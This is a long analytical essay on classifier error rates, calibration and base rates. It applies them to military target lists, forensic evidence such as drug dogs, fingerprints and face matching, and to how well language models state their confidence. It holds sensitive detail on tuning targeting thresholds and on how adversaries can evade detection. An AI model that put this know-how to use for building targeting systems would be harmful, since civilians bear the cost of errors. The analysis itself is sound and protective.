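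The duty covers only feasible precautions. In Wolf's reading, an army must take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, such as lost time, extra staff or missed targets. The army therefore still weighs the consequences of error, but it does so when it chooses its safeguards, not each time it considers a particular man.

The first stage is legal qualification, when the army decides which classes of people it may lawfully attack, such as active members of an armed group. Wolf sees few signs that states plan to give this task to AI. A mistake at this stage would carry through to the later stages. If the army's lawyers wrongly counted a group's civilian employees as fighters, even a perfectly accurate classifier would list all of them.

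Next the army chooses a method, which might be analysts alone or fewer analysts with software. If the slower method puts fewer civilians on the list, choosing it is a precaution, and the army must take that precaution if it is feasible. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should make more mistakes than people.

The army must also decide which features mark someone as a target. Some features, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, make a person a lawful target. Others are proxies that tend to accompany those features. A uniform is usually a very good proxy. Belonging to a WhatsApp group that includes a known militant, or changing phones often, is a weak one. Weak proxies can be strong in combination. In Wolf's illustration, a person with all ten of a system's features has a 90% chance of being a target. With nine features the chance falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one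 is missing, and with eight it might be 70%.

Wolf's first precaution with proxies is to measure how often the chosen combination is wrong. If it is wrong extremely often and nobody corrects it, attacks based on it may be indiscriminate, which the law forbids however burdensome it would be to do better. Below that level, the value of an improvement depends on the initial error rate. For every 1,000 people on the list, halving the errors removes 100 civilians if 200 were listed, but five if ten were. The same delay for extra computing could be obligatory in the first case but not in the second.

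The army then has to decide how many of the features a person must show to be listed. Wolf imagines a strict rule that lists only people who show all of them. Of the people it lists, 99 in 100 are targets, but it misses the half of all targets who don't show every feature. In a city with 10,000 fighters and 90,000 civilians, the army would list 5,000 fighters and about 50 civilians. Wolf calls this a false positive rate of one in 100, but one in 100 is the share of listed people who are civilians, or one minus the precision. The false positive rate usually means the share of civilians who are listed, which here is 50 in 90,000, or about 0.06%.

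Requiring only 90% of the features would catch more fighters but also list more civilians. Suppose the looser rule adds 3,000 fighters and 850 civilians, bringing the list to 8,000 fighters and 900 civilians. Civilians make up about 10% of the full list but 22% of the people added. A commander deciding whether to loosen the rule should look at the 22%. Wolf leaves the choice to the commander, who must weigh the missed fighters against the listed civilians. Applying the standard to the whole method therefore still requires choosing a threshold.

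### Finding the person and reviewing the list

Soldiers who meet an armed man in enemy uniform identify and locate him at the same moment. An army that picks names out of a database still has to find the people, perhaps weeks later, and can make a second kind of mistake in locating them. Wolf points out that established targeting procedures don't separate identifying people from locating them.

Suppose that the army uses Wolf's strict rule and lists 99 fighters and one civilian. It tracks them by their phones, but civilian relatives now have ten of the phones. If it attacks all 100, it will hit about 89 fighters and 11 civilians, even though it gave up half of its targets to keep civilians down to one in 100. A better list can't make up for poor tracking, because the army would still attack whoever has the phone. That makes this case different from *Illinois v. Gates*, in which the U.S. Supreme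 Court allowed strong evidence on one point to make up for weak evidence on another.

A human reviewer can remove civilians from the list before the tracking starts. Wolf's detection rate is the share of wrongly listed people whom the reviewer catches. Reviewers also reject some real fighters by mistake. At a threshold of 80, the army's system from the earlier example lists 80 fighters and 27 civilians. The table shows how different reviewers would change that list, assuming that the tracking then leads to the wrong person one time in ten and that this person is always a civilian.

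| Civilians rejected | Fighters rejected | Remaining list | Civilians on the list | Civilians among people attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 fighters, 27 civilians | 25% | 33% |
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 53 fighters, 18 civilians | 25% | 33% |
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | 72 fighters, 18 civilians | 20% | 28% |
| 2 in 3 | 1 in 10 | 72 fighters, 9 civilians | 11% | 20% |
| 8 in 9 | 1 in 10 | 72 fighters, 3 civilians | 4% | 14% |

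A reviewer who rejects a third of the civilians and a third of everyone else leaves the proportion of civilians unchanged. Review helps only if the reviewer can tell the two groups apart better than the program did. Even the best reviewer in the table can't bring the civilian share of the people attacked below 10%, because tracking errors occur after the review.

Wolf describes two ways to review a list. The reviewer can look at some of the program's data and ask whether the result seems right, which depends on time, training and a willingness to disagree with the result. People often trust such systems too much (automation bias). The reviewer can also check something that the program did not use. According to a disputed report in *+972 Magazine*, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that rated Gaza residents for membership of armed groups, checked only that the person was male. If all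 27 civilians on the army's list were men, that check would have a detection rate of zero. Looking up whether a man drives a taxi would probably do much better.

### How to show that a drug dog is reliable

*Florida v. Harris*, a case about the drug-detection dog Aldo, was largely about what counts as proof that a method works. The Florida Supreme Court had demanded the dog's record in the field, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought such a record was usually a poor guide to a dog's reliability (opinion on FindLaw). If a dog stays silent at a car full of drugs, the officer drives away and nobody learns of the mistake. If the dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that the driver had hidden well or had already removed. In a controlled test, the people running it know where the drugs are.

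The justices therefore let a court presume that a dog's signal gives probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after controlled testing, or if the dog has recently completed a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs. They thought police forces had their own reasons to train dogs well, since an unreliable dog wastes officers' time. The defendant may challenge the presumption by arguing that the tests were too easy or by questioning the handler. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* similarly provides for the accreditation of detection tools.

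The evidence about Aldo was thinner than this rule suggests. A private company had certified him for one year, and the certificate had expired. His handler, William Wheetley, trained with him for four hours a week, hiding drugs in some vehicles and buildings and leaving others empty. The training logs showed that Aldo always found the drugs and received the higher of two possible marks. Harris's lawyer did not challenge the training at the hearing, so the justices refused to consider later complaints that handlers who know where the drugs are may prompt the dog.

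Finding every hidden package shows that a dog has a low miss rate. A dog that signalled at every car would also find every package, and its signal would be worthless as grounds for a search. Probable cause depends on how often Aldo signalled at the empty vehicles, and the opinion gives no figure. A court that judges a method by its test results should ask for both its miss rate and its false alarm rate.

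The reasoning about field records applies even more strongly to an army, which often can't tell afterwards whom it missed or killed by mistake. Controlled tests on people whose status investigators have already established would be more informative than a record of past strikes.

### A ceiling on false positives in court

In September 2016, three years after *Harris*, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported to President Obama on forensic methods that compare features, such as the marks on two bullets or the ridges in two fingerprints. PCAST wrote that for a method to count as reliable, its false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent", and perhaps much less for some uses. It didn't explain how it arrived at 5%.

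PCAST distinguished foundational validity, which is whether a method can work in principle, from validity as applied, which is whether the examiner used it reliably in the case at hand. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST would accept foundational validity only if it had been tested in several studies, run by people with no stake in the result, that gave many examiners many samples with known answers. It did not accept experience, certification or professional codes as substitutes. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases because the FBI knew of only one mistake in that many identifications, which assumes that every mistake had come to light.

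PCAST also gave rules for reporting the false positive rate. A study with no errors in 100 tests doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a method with a true rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of also making no errors. PCAST would tell a jury that the rate could be as high as 3%. After ten tests with no errors, it could be as high as 26%. Inconclusive tests should not count in the total. If an examiner gives 990 inconclusive answers and ten false matches, the false positive rate is 100%, not 1%.

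PCAST's verdicts did not depend much on its ceiling. It accepted fingerprint comparison based on two good studies, in which the false positive rates could be as high as one in 306 and one in 18. The second rate is about 5.6%, which is over the ceiling. PCAST found that firearms comparison fell short because nobody had repeated the only good study, even though that study put the rate at one in 66, or 1.5%, and at most one in 46. The ceiling is also easier to meet than it sounds. The army's system would meet it at a threshold of 80, where it flags 3% of civilians, although a quarter of the people it flags are civilians.

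The report divided lawyers and scientists. PCAST (2017) responded to comments on it in an addendum. In January 2021 the US Justice Department rejected the report's main claims, while noting that several courts had relied on it to limit what firearms examiners could say. According to Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, the department argued that examiners state their conclusions in words and do not measure anything, and that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners or cases. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, asked the department to withdraw its statement. The department is right that error rates vary, but this is a reason to test each laboratory and examiner, as PCAST recommended.

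PCAST's report had a moderate effect on trials. Temple Law School's *"Trumpian" Forensics* (2021), a critique of the department's statement, found that in the cases it discusses, the report helped to limit examiners' conclusions but never led a court to ban the testimony. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a review of more than a century of rulings, found that judges began to question firearms examiners in large numbers only after scientists had published their criticisms. The Supreme Court's 1993 test for expert evidence had made little difference. The argument over firearms error rates was still going on in March 2026, when Undark reported on it.

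A limit on one kind of error can also draw attention away from the other. Cuellar (2024), in *The Neglected Error*, points out that many studies of firearms examiners report only false positives. Examiners also rule guns out, often on intuition, and few studies test how often they do so wrongly. If only two people could have fired a shot, wrongly ruling out one person's gun amounts to accusing the other.

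### Neyman-Pearson classification

Engineers have a more exact version of PCAST's ceiling, called Neyman-Pearson classification. The user sets the highest acceptable rate for the more serious error, and the designer looks for the rule that makes the other error as rare as possible within that limit. For the army, this means minimising the share of fighters it misses while flagging no more than, say, 3% of civilians. If the designer knew exactly how likely each set of records was among fighters and among civilians, the best rule would be a likelihood ratio test like the one Kaplow uses, and the limit would determine its critical value.

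In practice the designer has only a sample, so the cap needs a safety margin. At a threshold of 80, the army's system flags 27 of the 900 test civilians, which is exactly 3%. But if the army chose 80 for that reason, the true rate among all civilians would be about as likely to be above 3% as below it. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 3%, the army needs a number of flags so low that a system with a true rate of 3% would produce that number or fewer at most 5% of the time. Under the binomial distribution, the limit is 18 of the 900. The army would have to raise its threshold until the system flagged only 18 test civilians. It would then miss between 20 and 50 of the 100 fighters, since it misses 20 at a threshold of 80 and 50 at 95.

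Small samples make strict caps impossible to verify. If a system's true rate is α, the chance that none of n test civilians passes the threshold is (1 − α)^n. For a 1% cap, this chance falls below 5% only when n is at least 299. PCAST's figure of 3% after 100 tests with no false positives comes from the same formula, because 0.97^100 is a little under 5%.

Simić (2020), in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, tried a simple version of the method without a safety margin. A neural network classified small samples of numbers by whether they came from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Simić compared each new score with the scores of thousands of examples not used in training. With a 5% cap on the false positive rate, the actual rate on fresh data was 5.3%. With a 1% cap, the actual rate was 1.0%, but the miss rate rose from 10% to 20%. The cap did not hold for some samples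 from kinds of distribution that were absent from the training data.

Capping one type of error can leave the other unacceptably high. Rava and Gang (2026) show this in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, using data on 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. They capped the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders at 25%. The ordinary method stayed within the cap, but it labelled far more than 25% of reoffenders as non-reoffenders.

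Their alternative caps both error rates and, like Chow's reject option, uses two cutoffs and leaves everyone between them undecided. The designer tries every pair of cutoffs on test data, keeps the pairs that pass a statistical check for both errors, and combines them into the rule that decides the most cases. With enough attempts, a pair that exceeds a cap could pass by luck, so the check limits the chance that any such pair passes, however many the designer tries. The user can require, for instance, a 95% chance that both true error rates are within their caps.

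Simulations show why the check matters. With caps of 10%, a competing method that only required the errors in the test data to stay within the caps broke at least one of them in 50% to 77% of runs, depending on how much the two classes overlapped. Rava and Gang's method did so in at most 0.5%. The price is indecision. For the COMPAS defendants, they report these results:

| Cap on both error rates | Defendants left undecided |
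|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

At a cap of 20%, the program classifies almost no cases, which shows that the score separates the two groups too poorly for anyone to be both accurate and decisive.

Rava and Gang calculate each error rate only among people who receive a decision, as PCAST did with inconclusive tests. But a court or an army must also deal with the rest, usually by following a legal default. A defendant whose guilt remains uncertain goes free, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. These defaults change the error rates across everyone. Suppose that judges treated every undecided defendant as harmless, and that reoffenders were as likely as others to be undecided. At a cap of 25%, the program would then identify only a little over a quarter of the people who reoffended.

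The guarantee still holds if fighters become rarer or more common, because it concerns the error rate within each group. It fails if members of a group start to behave differently. If civilians in a besieged town start changing phones and addresses as often as fighters do, the army's old test data no longer describe them. Fighters who learn which behavior the system flags will also change their habits.

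### A reliable method and a weak case

An error rate is an average, and the rate within a particular group can be very different. Suppose that 30 of the 900 test civilians are taxi drivers and that the system flags 12 of them, along with 15 of the other 870 civilians. The overall false positive rate is 3%, but it is 40% for taxi drivers and under 2% for everyone else. An officer who knows that the man on the list drives a taxi has a poor reason to attack him, even though the method as a whole would meet the 3% cap.

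The U.S. Supreme Court allowed for this in *Harris* by letting a defendant show that, even if a dog is generally reliable, the handler prompted it or the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. PCAST's second question, about validity as applied, has the same purpose. Supporters of the fourth position therefore need both a rule for the method and a rule for how poor the grounds in an individual case may be before the officer must ignore the score.

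Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, propose finding weak cases by letting defence lawyers choose which error to measure and which inputs to test the prosecution's software on, so that the tests resemble the client's case. Their main example is software that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixture from several people. More than 20 factors affect how well it works, including the number of contributors and the amount of DNA. In one 2016 case, two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample. General validation studies may not cover the combination of factors in a given case, and the people who run them often have an interest in the outcome. The chief executive of the company behind TrueAllele, one such program, co-wrote seven of the eight validation studies the paper mentions.

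A man on a target list has no lawyer, so someone inside the army would have to test the system on civilians like him. For many people, that test will include only a handful of cases. If the system flagged none of ten similar civilians, the true rate at which it flags such civilians could still be as high as 26%.

### Comparing a system with people

A common defence of a classifier is that it does as well as the people it replaces. This requires measuring how well those people do, because guesses are often far too generous. PCAST cites an online experiment in which mock jurors estimated that a fingerprint examiner would wrongly declare a match about once in 5.5 million comparisons. The two good studies of examiners were consistent with rates thousands of times higher. No program could meet the standard the jurors imagined, and a program that matched real examiners would do much worse than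 the jurors expected.

The measurement is difficult. The examiners in the fingerprint studies knew that researchers were testing them, and PCAST warned that their error rate in ordinary work might be higher. It recommended mixing test samples into routine casework, as the US Transportation Security Administration does when it sends hidden weapons through airport checkpoints. An army could measure its reviewers' detection rate in the same way, by adding the files of known civilians to the list they review and removing them before any attack.

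A fair comparison also needs to test analysts and software on the same cases and report both error rates, since software might wrongly list civilians at the same rate as analysts but miss twice as many fighters. Speed matters too. If analysts list 100 people a month and software lists 1,000, and one in ten of the people listed is a civilian either way, the number of civilians added to the list each month rises from 10 to 100.

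## Whether a score can be read as a probability

The cutoff from the cost formula applies to the probability that a person or thing belongs to the target class, but a classifier outputs only a score. If the score is not that probability, the cutoff loses its legal justification, even if lawmakers weighed the costs carefully.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose cutoffs for deciding whether a photo or recording is authentic. A commander would need a probability of 0.95 before using force in a populated area, 0.85 in an uninhabited one and 0.70 for a reversible, non-violent response. A US court would admit the item if its likelihood ratio was at least 10. Their software combines the scores of several checks, such as a watermark detector and a signed record of the file's origin. If three checks each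 score 0.6 and count at full weight, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.936, which the software converts into a likelihood ratio of about 15, enough for the court to admit the item. But that result depends on what a score of 0.6 means. If it meant that a check, starting from even odds, made authenticity 60% likely, three independent checks would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and the item would miss the court's cutoff.

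### Similarity, ranking and probability

A face-matching program turns each photo into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The result is a similarity score, which measures how alike the two faces look to that program. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by US scientific advisers, warns that these scores "cannot be interpreted as likelihoods, probabilities" or percentage matches. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, gives the scores of four programs for two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart:

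| Program | Score | Share of different-person pairs that score as high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Cogent Thales, 2014 | 2521 | 48% | Failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | Failed match |

Programs score on different scales, so 0.4118 is strong evidence from one program while 2521 is almost worthless from another. Yet some police software displays scores in forms such as "Match 96.03%", according to an expert affidavit on the website of NACDL (2019), an association of American defence lawyers. An officer could easily read that as a 96% chance of having the right person. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a blurred photo of the right person can score as low as a sharp photo of a stranger.

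A higher ranking score means a higher chance of belonging to the target class. Until someone converts such scores, only their order has meaning, as *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) explains. An army could halve every score on its list, along with the threshold, without changing who is flagged.

If a score is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 cases scored 0.70 are positive. Calibration alone is not enough. If a tenth of the people in a town are fighters, a program that gives everyone a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish fighters from anyone else. A cutoff based on the harm from each kind of error needs a score that is calibrated and also separates the cases.

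### A raw 0.90 that means 0.70

To test calibration, developers need held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used to build the program. Suppose a second army program scores each truck in drone images from 0 to 1 for being military. The army sets aside 500 trucks that soldiers have inspected on the ground, groups them by score and counts the military trucks in each group.

| Average score | Trucks | Military trucks | Share that are military |
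|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

A plot of the last column against the first is called a reliability diagram. For a calibrated program the points lie on the diagonal, but here they all fall below it, so the program is overconfident. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and share weighted by the number of trucks, is about 0.10. It depends on how the cases are grouped, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide group.

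The simplest correction replaces each score with the share in its group, so 0.90 becomes 0.70. Isotonic regression, a more flexible version, lets the data determine the groups and requires only that the corrected value never falls as the raw score rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Fitted to this table, it turns 0.90 into about 0.73, because one curve has to fit all five groups. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it is more likely than Platt scaling to fit chance patterns in the data, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) points out. Developers should therefore check the correction on cases they did not use to fit it.

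Correcting the scores can greatly reduce calibration error. On one test set in *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling cut the error from 0.157 to 0.039, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.032.

With a cutoff of 0.85, the army would treat a truck with a raw score of 0.90 as a target, but the truck's corrected score of 0.70 is below the cutoff. If the army attacked it anyway, it would be acting as if a wrongful attack were at most 2.3 times as bad as a missed target, although it had chosen a ratio of 5.7. Correction cannot make the program better at telling trucks apart. After correction, none of the five groups reaches 0.85, so the army would need other evidence before attacking any truck in them.

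### Likelihood ratios and groups

Forensic laboratories often convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, leaving the court to combine it with the other evidence. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) describes a shift towards this practice in facial comparison. The conversion needs photo pairs known to show the same person and pairs known to show different people. However, Neumann and Ausdemore (2019) argue in *Defence Against the Modern Arts* that several models for weighing forensic evidence rely on ad hoc strategies that are not scientifically sound.

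A conversion that is accurate on average can also be wrong for a particular suspect. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) created 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and tested eight face-matching programs on images of them. The groups hardly differed on passport photos. On security-camera stills and video, using a single conversion for everyone overstated the evidence against some groups and understated it against others. Compared with the average across groups, the likelihood ratio was about 2.1 times too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European ones, a more than fivefold gap between the two groups.

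The exact size of the difference is uncertain. A second image generator roughly halved it, and one of two sets of real faces showed a much smaller difference, although both sets confirmed that the evidence was overstated for Indian faces and understated for white ones. Converting scores separately for each group did not improve the overall measure of performance, so a laboratory that looked only at that measure would have missed the problem. Engineers have a stricter requirement, multicalibration, under which probabilities must match outcomes within each specified subgroup. Testing for it would reveal this error if someone thought to specify the groups, and would also reveal the error for the taxi drivers whom the army's first program flags so often.

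### What breaks calibration

Calibration depends on both the program and the cases used to test it. When the army moves its truck program to a region where farmers drive old military trucks, the same images produce the same scores, but fewer of the high-scoring trucks are military. If only the proportion of military trucks has changed, the army can correct the scores with arithmetic. If the trucks themselves look different, the army has to test again.

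Unfamiliar inputs can raise scores as well as lower them. Grother warns that comparing a normal photo with one only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores even when they show different people. Police who try to sharpen a poor image may make errors more likely. The Interpol review cites a 2024 study in which software that adds detail to faces raised the error rate of a face-matching system. Detectors of forged images have a similar weakness. Many score between 92% and 99% on the collections researchers use, but often do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of forgery and on images from social media.

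Calibration sometimes holds on data different from the data it was fitted to. Geradts fitted a conversion from scores to likelihood ratios using only artificial faces, and on real surveillance images it did nearly as well as one fitted to the real images. But this was the best of several combinations. Another gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs a likelihood ratio above 1, which counts as evidence that they were the same person.

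People who want to avoid detection change the cases deliberately. If the enemy learns what the truck program looks for and disguises half of the 28 military trucks in the top group so that they score 0.10, the top group is left with 14 military trucks and 12 civilian ones. Only 54% of the trucks with a corrected score of 0.70 are then military. In the bottom group, the share of military trucks rises from 5% to 9%. Relying on the scores now puts civilians at greater risk in the top group and soldiers at greater risk in the bottom group, and the program's output doesn't show that anything has changed.

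Wrong labels are harder to notice because the calibration test relies on them. If the army can't inspect trucks on the ground, it may use its analysts' past judgements as labels. Suppose the analysts called 28 of the 40 top-scoring trucks military, but only 21 of the 40 were. The program would pass a test at 0.70, although the true share of military trucks would be 53%. The test would measure how well the program predicts the analysts' judgements, much as a test of COMPAS measures how well it predicts rearrest. If an army records everyone it kills as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise, nearly every strike will seem to confirm the program's scores. Label errors can also make a program look worse than it is. In police photo databases, one person sometimes appears under two names, and a correct match between the two entries then counts as a false one.

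Even with correct labels, there may be too few of them. If 28 of 40 trucks are military, the true share among such trucks could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse. The model was assumed to be perfectly calibrated, yet for patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the estimated risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the tests. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without, but Riley and colleagues treat this only as a starting point.

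Police and armies often have few test cases with known answers. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, examined a published method for judging whether cocaine is of high purity, which prosecutors in some countries may treat as a sign of trafficking. Its developers had tested it on eight low-purity samples, and it classified six (75%) correctly. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%, so the method might wrongly label more than half of low-purity samples. Only testing more samples of known purity would narrow that range.

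### Two kinds of 0.5

A score of 0.5 can mean that there is strong evidence on both sides or that there is hardly any evidence at all. Suppose the army has watched one truck for a month. It delivers to a military base but also to several markets, and of 100 trucks that behaved the same way, 50 were military. A second truck appeared this morning, and the army has records of only two like it, one of them military. Both trucks get a probability of 0.5. If the army then finds that one more truck like each of them was military, the estimate rises to 50.5% for the first truck and 67% for the second. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument and distinguished it from the argument's probability.

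If the army had to decide at once, the cost formula would give the same answer for both trucks, because the expected cost of a mistake depends only on the probability. If the army can wait, the difference between the trucks matters, because a day's surveillance may settle the status of the second but will probably reveal little about the first. The Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify a target therefore matters more in practice for the second truck, although both are in doubt under Article 52(3). The weight of the evidence matters for high scores too. A score of 0.95 that depends on one intercepted call may pass a numerical cutoff without meeting Haque's requirement that the evidence be reliable enough to justify a belief.

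An ordinary calibration test can't separate the two kinds of doubt. If half of the trucks in each group turn out to be military, 0.5 is correct for both. Some methods report more than a single number:

- An ensemble trains several copies of a program on different samples of the data. If every copy gives a truck about 0.5, the evidence is probably balanced. If their scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, the program has probably seen too few trucks like it.
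- Dempster-Shafer theory, from which the rule for combining authenticity scores comes, divides support between "military", "civilian" and "undetermined". Balanced evidence might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and thin evidence 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.
- Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to return a set of labels that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. When it can't exclude either label, it returns both.

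Each has a weakness. Copies trained on similar data can agree about something that none of them has seen before. Dempster-Shafer theory requires someone to decide how much support to leave undetermined. Conformal prediction may return both labels for either kind of doubt, and its guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. These methods are also hard to check because, as *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) points out, overall calibration measures depend mostly on familiar cases and barely on outliers.

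### How well AI models state their confidence

An analyst can ask a language model whether a report describes a threat and how sure it is, and some models also accept images. The stated confidence is generated text, which *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) contrasts with a measured error rate. The model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often it is right when it expresses confidence.

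ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a probability with every answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test, at 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, came last with 0.367.

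A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on chart reading and on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, and asked them for a confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, charts | 97.9 | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, charts | 97.8 | 84.3% |
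| GPT-5.6-sol, documents, answers stated at 90 or more | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, documents, answers stated at 90 or more | 93.5 | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol was almost perfectly calibrated on charts but 17 points overconfident on documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint best in *ConfidenceBench*, was 13 points overconfident on charts. The document figures come from the harder version of the test, in which the folder also held irrelevant files. The gaps on documents are probably somewhat too large, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong when they were worded differently, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Newer versions of these models may do better, but an organisation would have to measure that on its own task.

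Averages can also hide whether a model's confidence depends on the case it is judging. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that describe an image, reason about it, answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced one part of the text, such as the image description, with a different version and measured how much the confidence changed. Changing the description made almost no difference in about 40% of comparisons, and in 82% to 90% after training meant to improve calibration. Hiding all of the model's earlier text raised its confidence. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" did not systematically lower it.

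One of the trained models had a calibration error of only 0.081, so its confidence was fairly reliable by the usual test. Yang and colleagues think that a model could achieve this by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Its 0.9 would then resemble the Blue Bus Company's share of the town's buses, which is accurate as a rate but gives no information about the particular bus that caused the accident. It is still unclear whether the largest models share this fault. A model's internal signals may be a better source than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether they are right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal reduced the error substantially.

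### Which legal uses survive

Some uses of a score need only the right order, and others need the right size.

| Use | What the score must get right | Effect of poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tips, posts or photos people look at first | Order | None |
| Capping the false positive rate at a tested cutoff | Order, on cases like the test cases | None |
| Setting a cutoff from the costs of error | Size | The cutoff no longer reflects the costs |
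| Lowering the cutoff for a more valuable target | Size, for each case | The error varies from target to target |
| Multiplying probabilities across several stages | Size, at every stage | The errors multiply |
| Telling an officer or a court how likely a match is | Size | The listener is misled |

American police generally use face recognition to produce leads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. For this, the software usually applies no threshold and returns the most similar faces in order. The ranking can be useful even when the program nearly fails. In one test with a badly blurred photo and a database of 12 million people, two programs ranked the right person 16th and 42nd. Either list could help an investigator, but neither would justify arresting the person ranked first.

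A search without a threshold returns names even when the person in the photo isn't in the database. The New York police system produces lists of 200 or more candidates. If at most one of 200 candidates is the right person, their average chance of being that person is no more than 0.5%, far below any reading of probable cause. The top candidate usually has a higher chance, but the list doesn't show how much higher. Police need evidence that did not come from the same photo, such as a witness or a phone record.

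The cap on false positives still works even when the score can't be read as a probability. If developers find that 3% of civilians in the held-out data score above 80, the measured false positive rate at that threshold is 3%, whether a score of 80 means a 60% or a 95% probability.

Doubt rules are particularly vulnerable to overconfidence. An officer who sees a score of 0.90 may conclude that there is little doubt and attack, when the true probability of 0.70 would have counted as doubt and protected the people in the truck. Underconfidence adds doubt, so the army holds back. An army that can't measure its program's calibration can't assume that these errors will balance out, and it should never rely on a raw score to find that there is no doubt.

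## How base rates change what a threshold means

If the army calibrates a program in one town and uses it in another where fighters are rarer, the program's probabilities will be too high, even if fighters and civilians behave the same way in both towns. A flag is equally strong evidence in either town, but a person in the second town was less likely to be a fighter before being flagged.

### The same flag in three places

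Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate. Flagged fighters make up b × (1 − m) of the population, and flagged civilians make up (1 − b) × f. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the precision:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

This is Bayes' rule, which Finkelstein and Fairley wanted experts to teach to jurors. Suppose a program misses 10% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians, and the army uses it to screen 100,000 people in each of three places.

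| Base rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 18,000 of 20,000 | 800 of 80,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 8% |

The program and its threshold are the same in all three places. In the first, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter exceeds the 91% cutoff based on Blackstone's ratio. In the second, it falls just short of the balance of probabilities. In the third, 11 of every 12 flagged people are civilians.

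The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by (1 − m)/f, which here is 0.9/0.01, or 90. Odds of 1 to 4 become 90 to 4, and odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999. Precision is 50% where one person in 91 is a fighter.

The chance that the man with the score of 87 is a fighter also depends on the base rate where he lives. A score in his range is 15 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian. In the test population, where one person in ten was a fighter, that gave him a 63% chance of being one. If one person in 100 in his own town is a fighter, his chance is 13%, and if half are, it is 94%. A legal standard expressed as a likelihood ratio also produces different levels of certainty at different base rates. If a court admits any photo with a ratio of at least 10, a photo that just meets the standard is 91% likely to be genuine when half the photos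 from its source are genuine, and 9% likely when one in 100 is.
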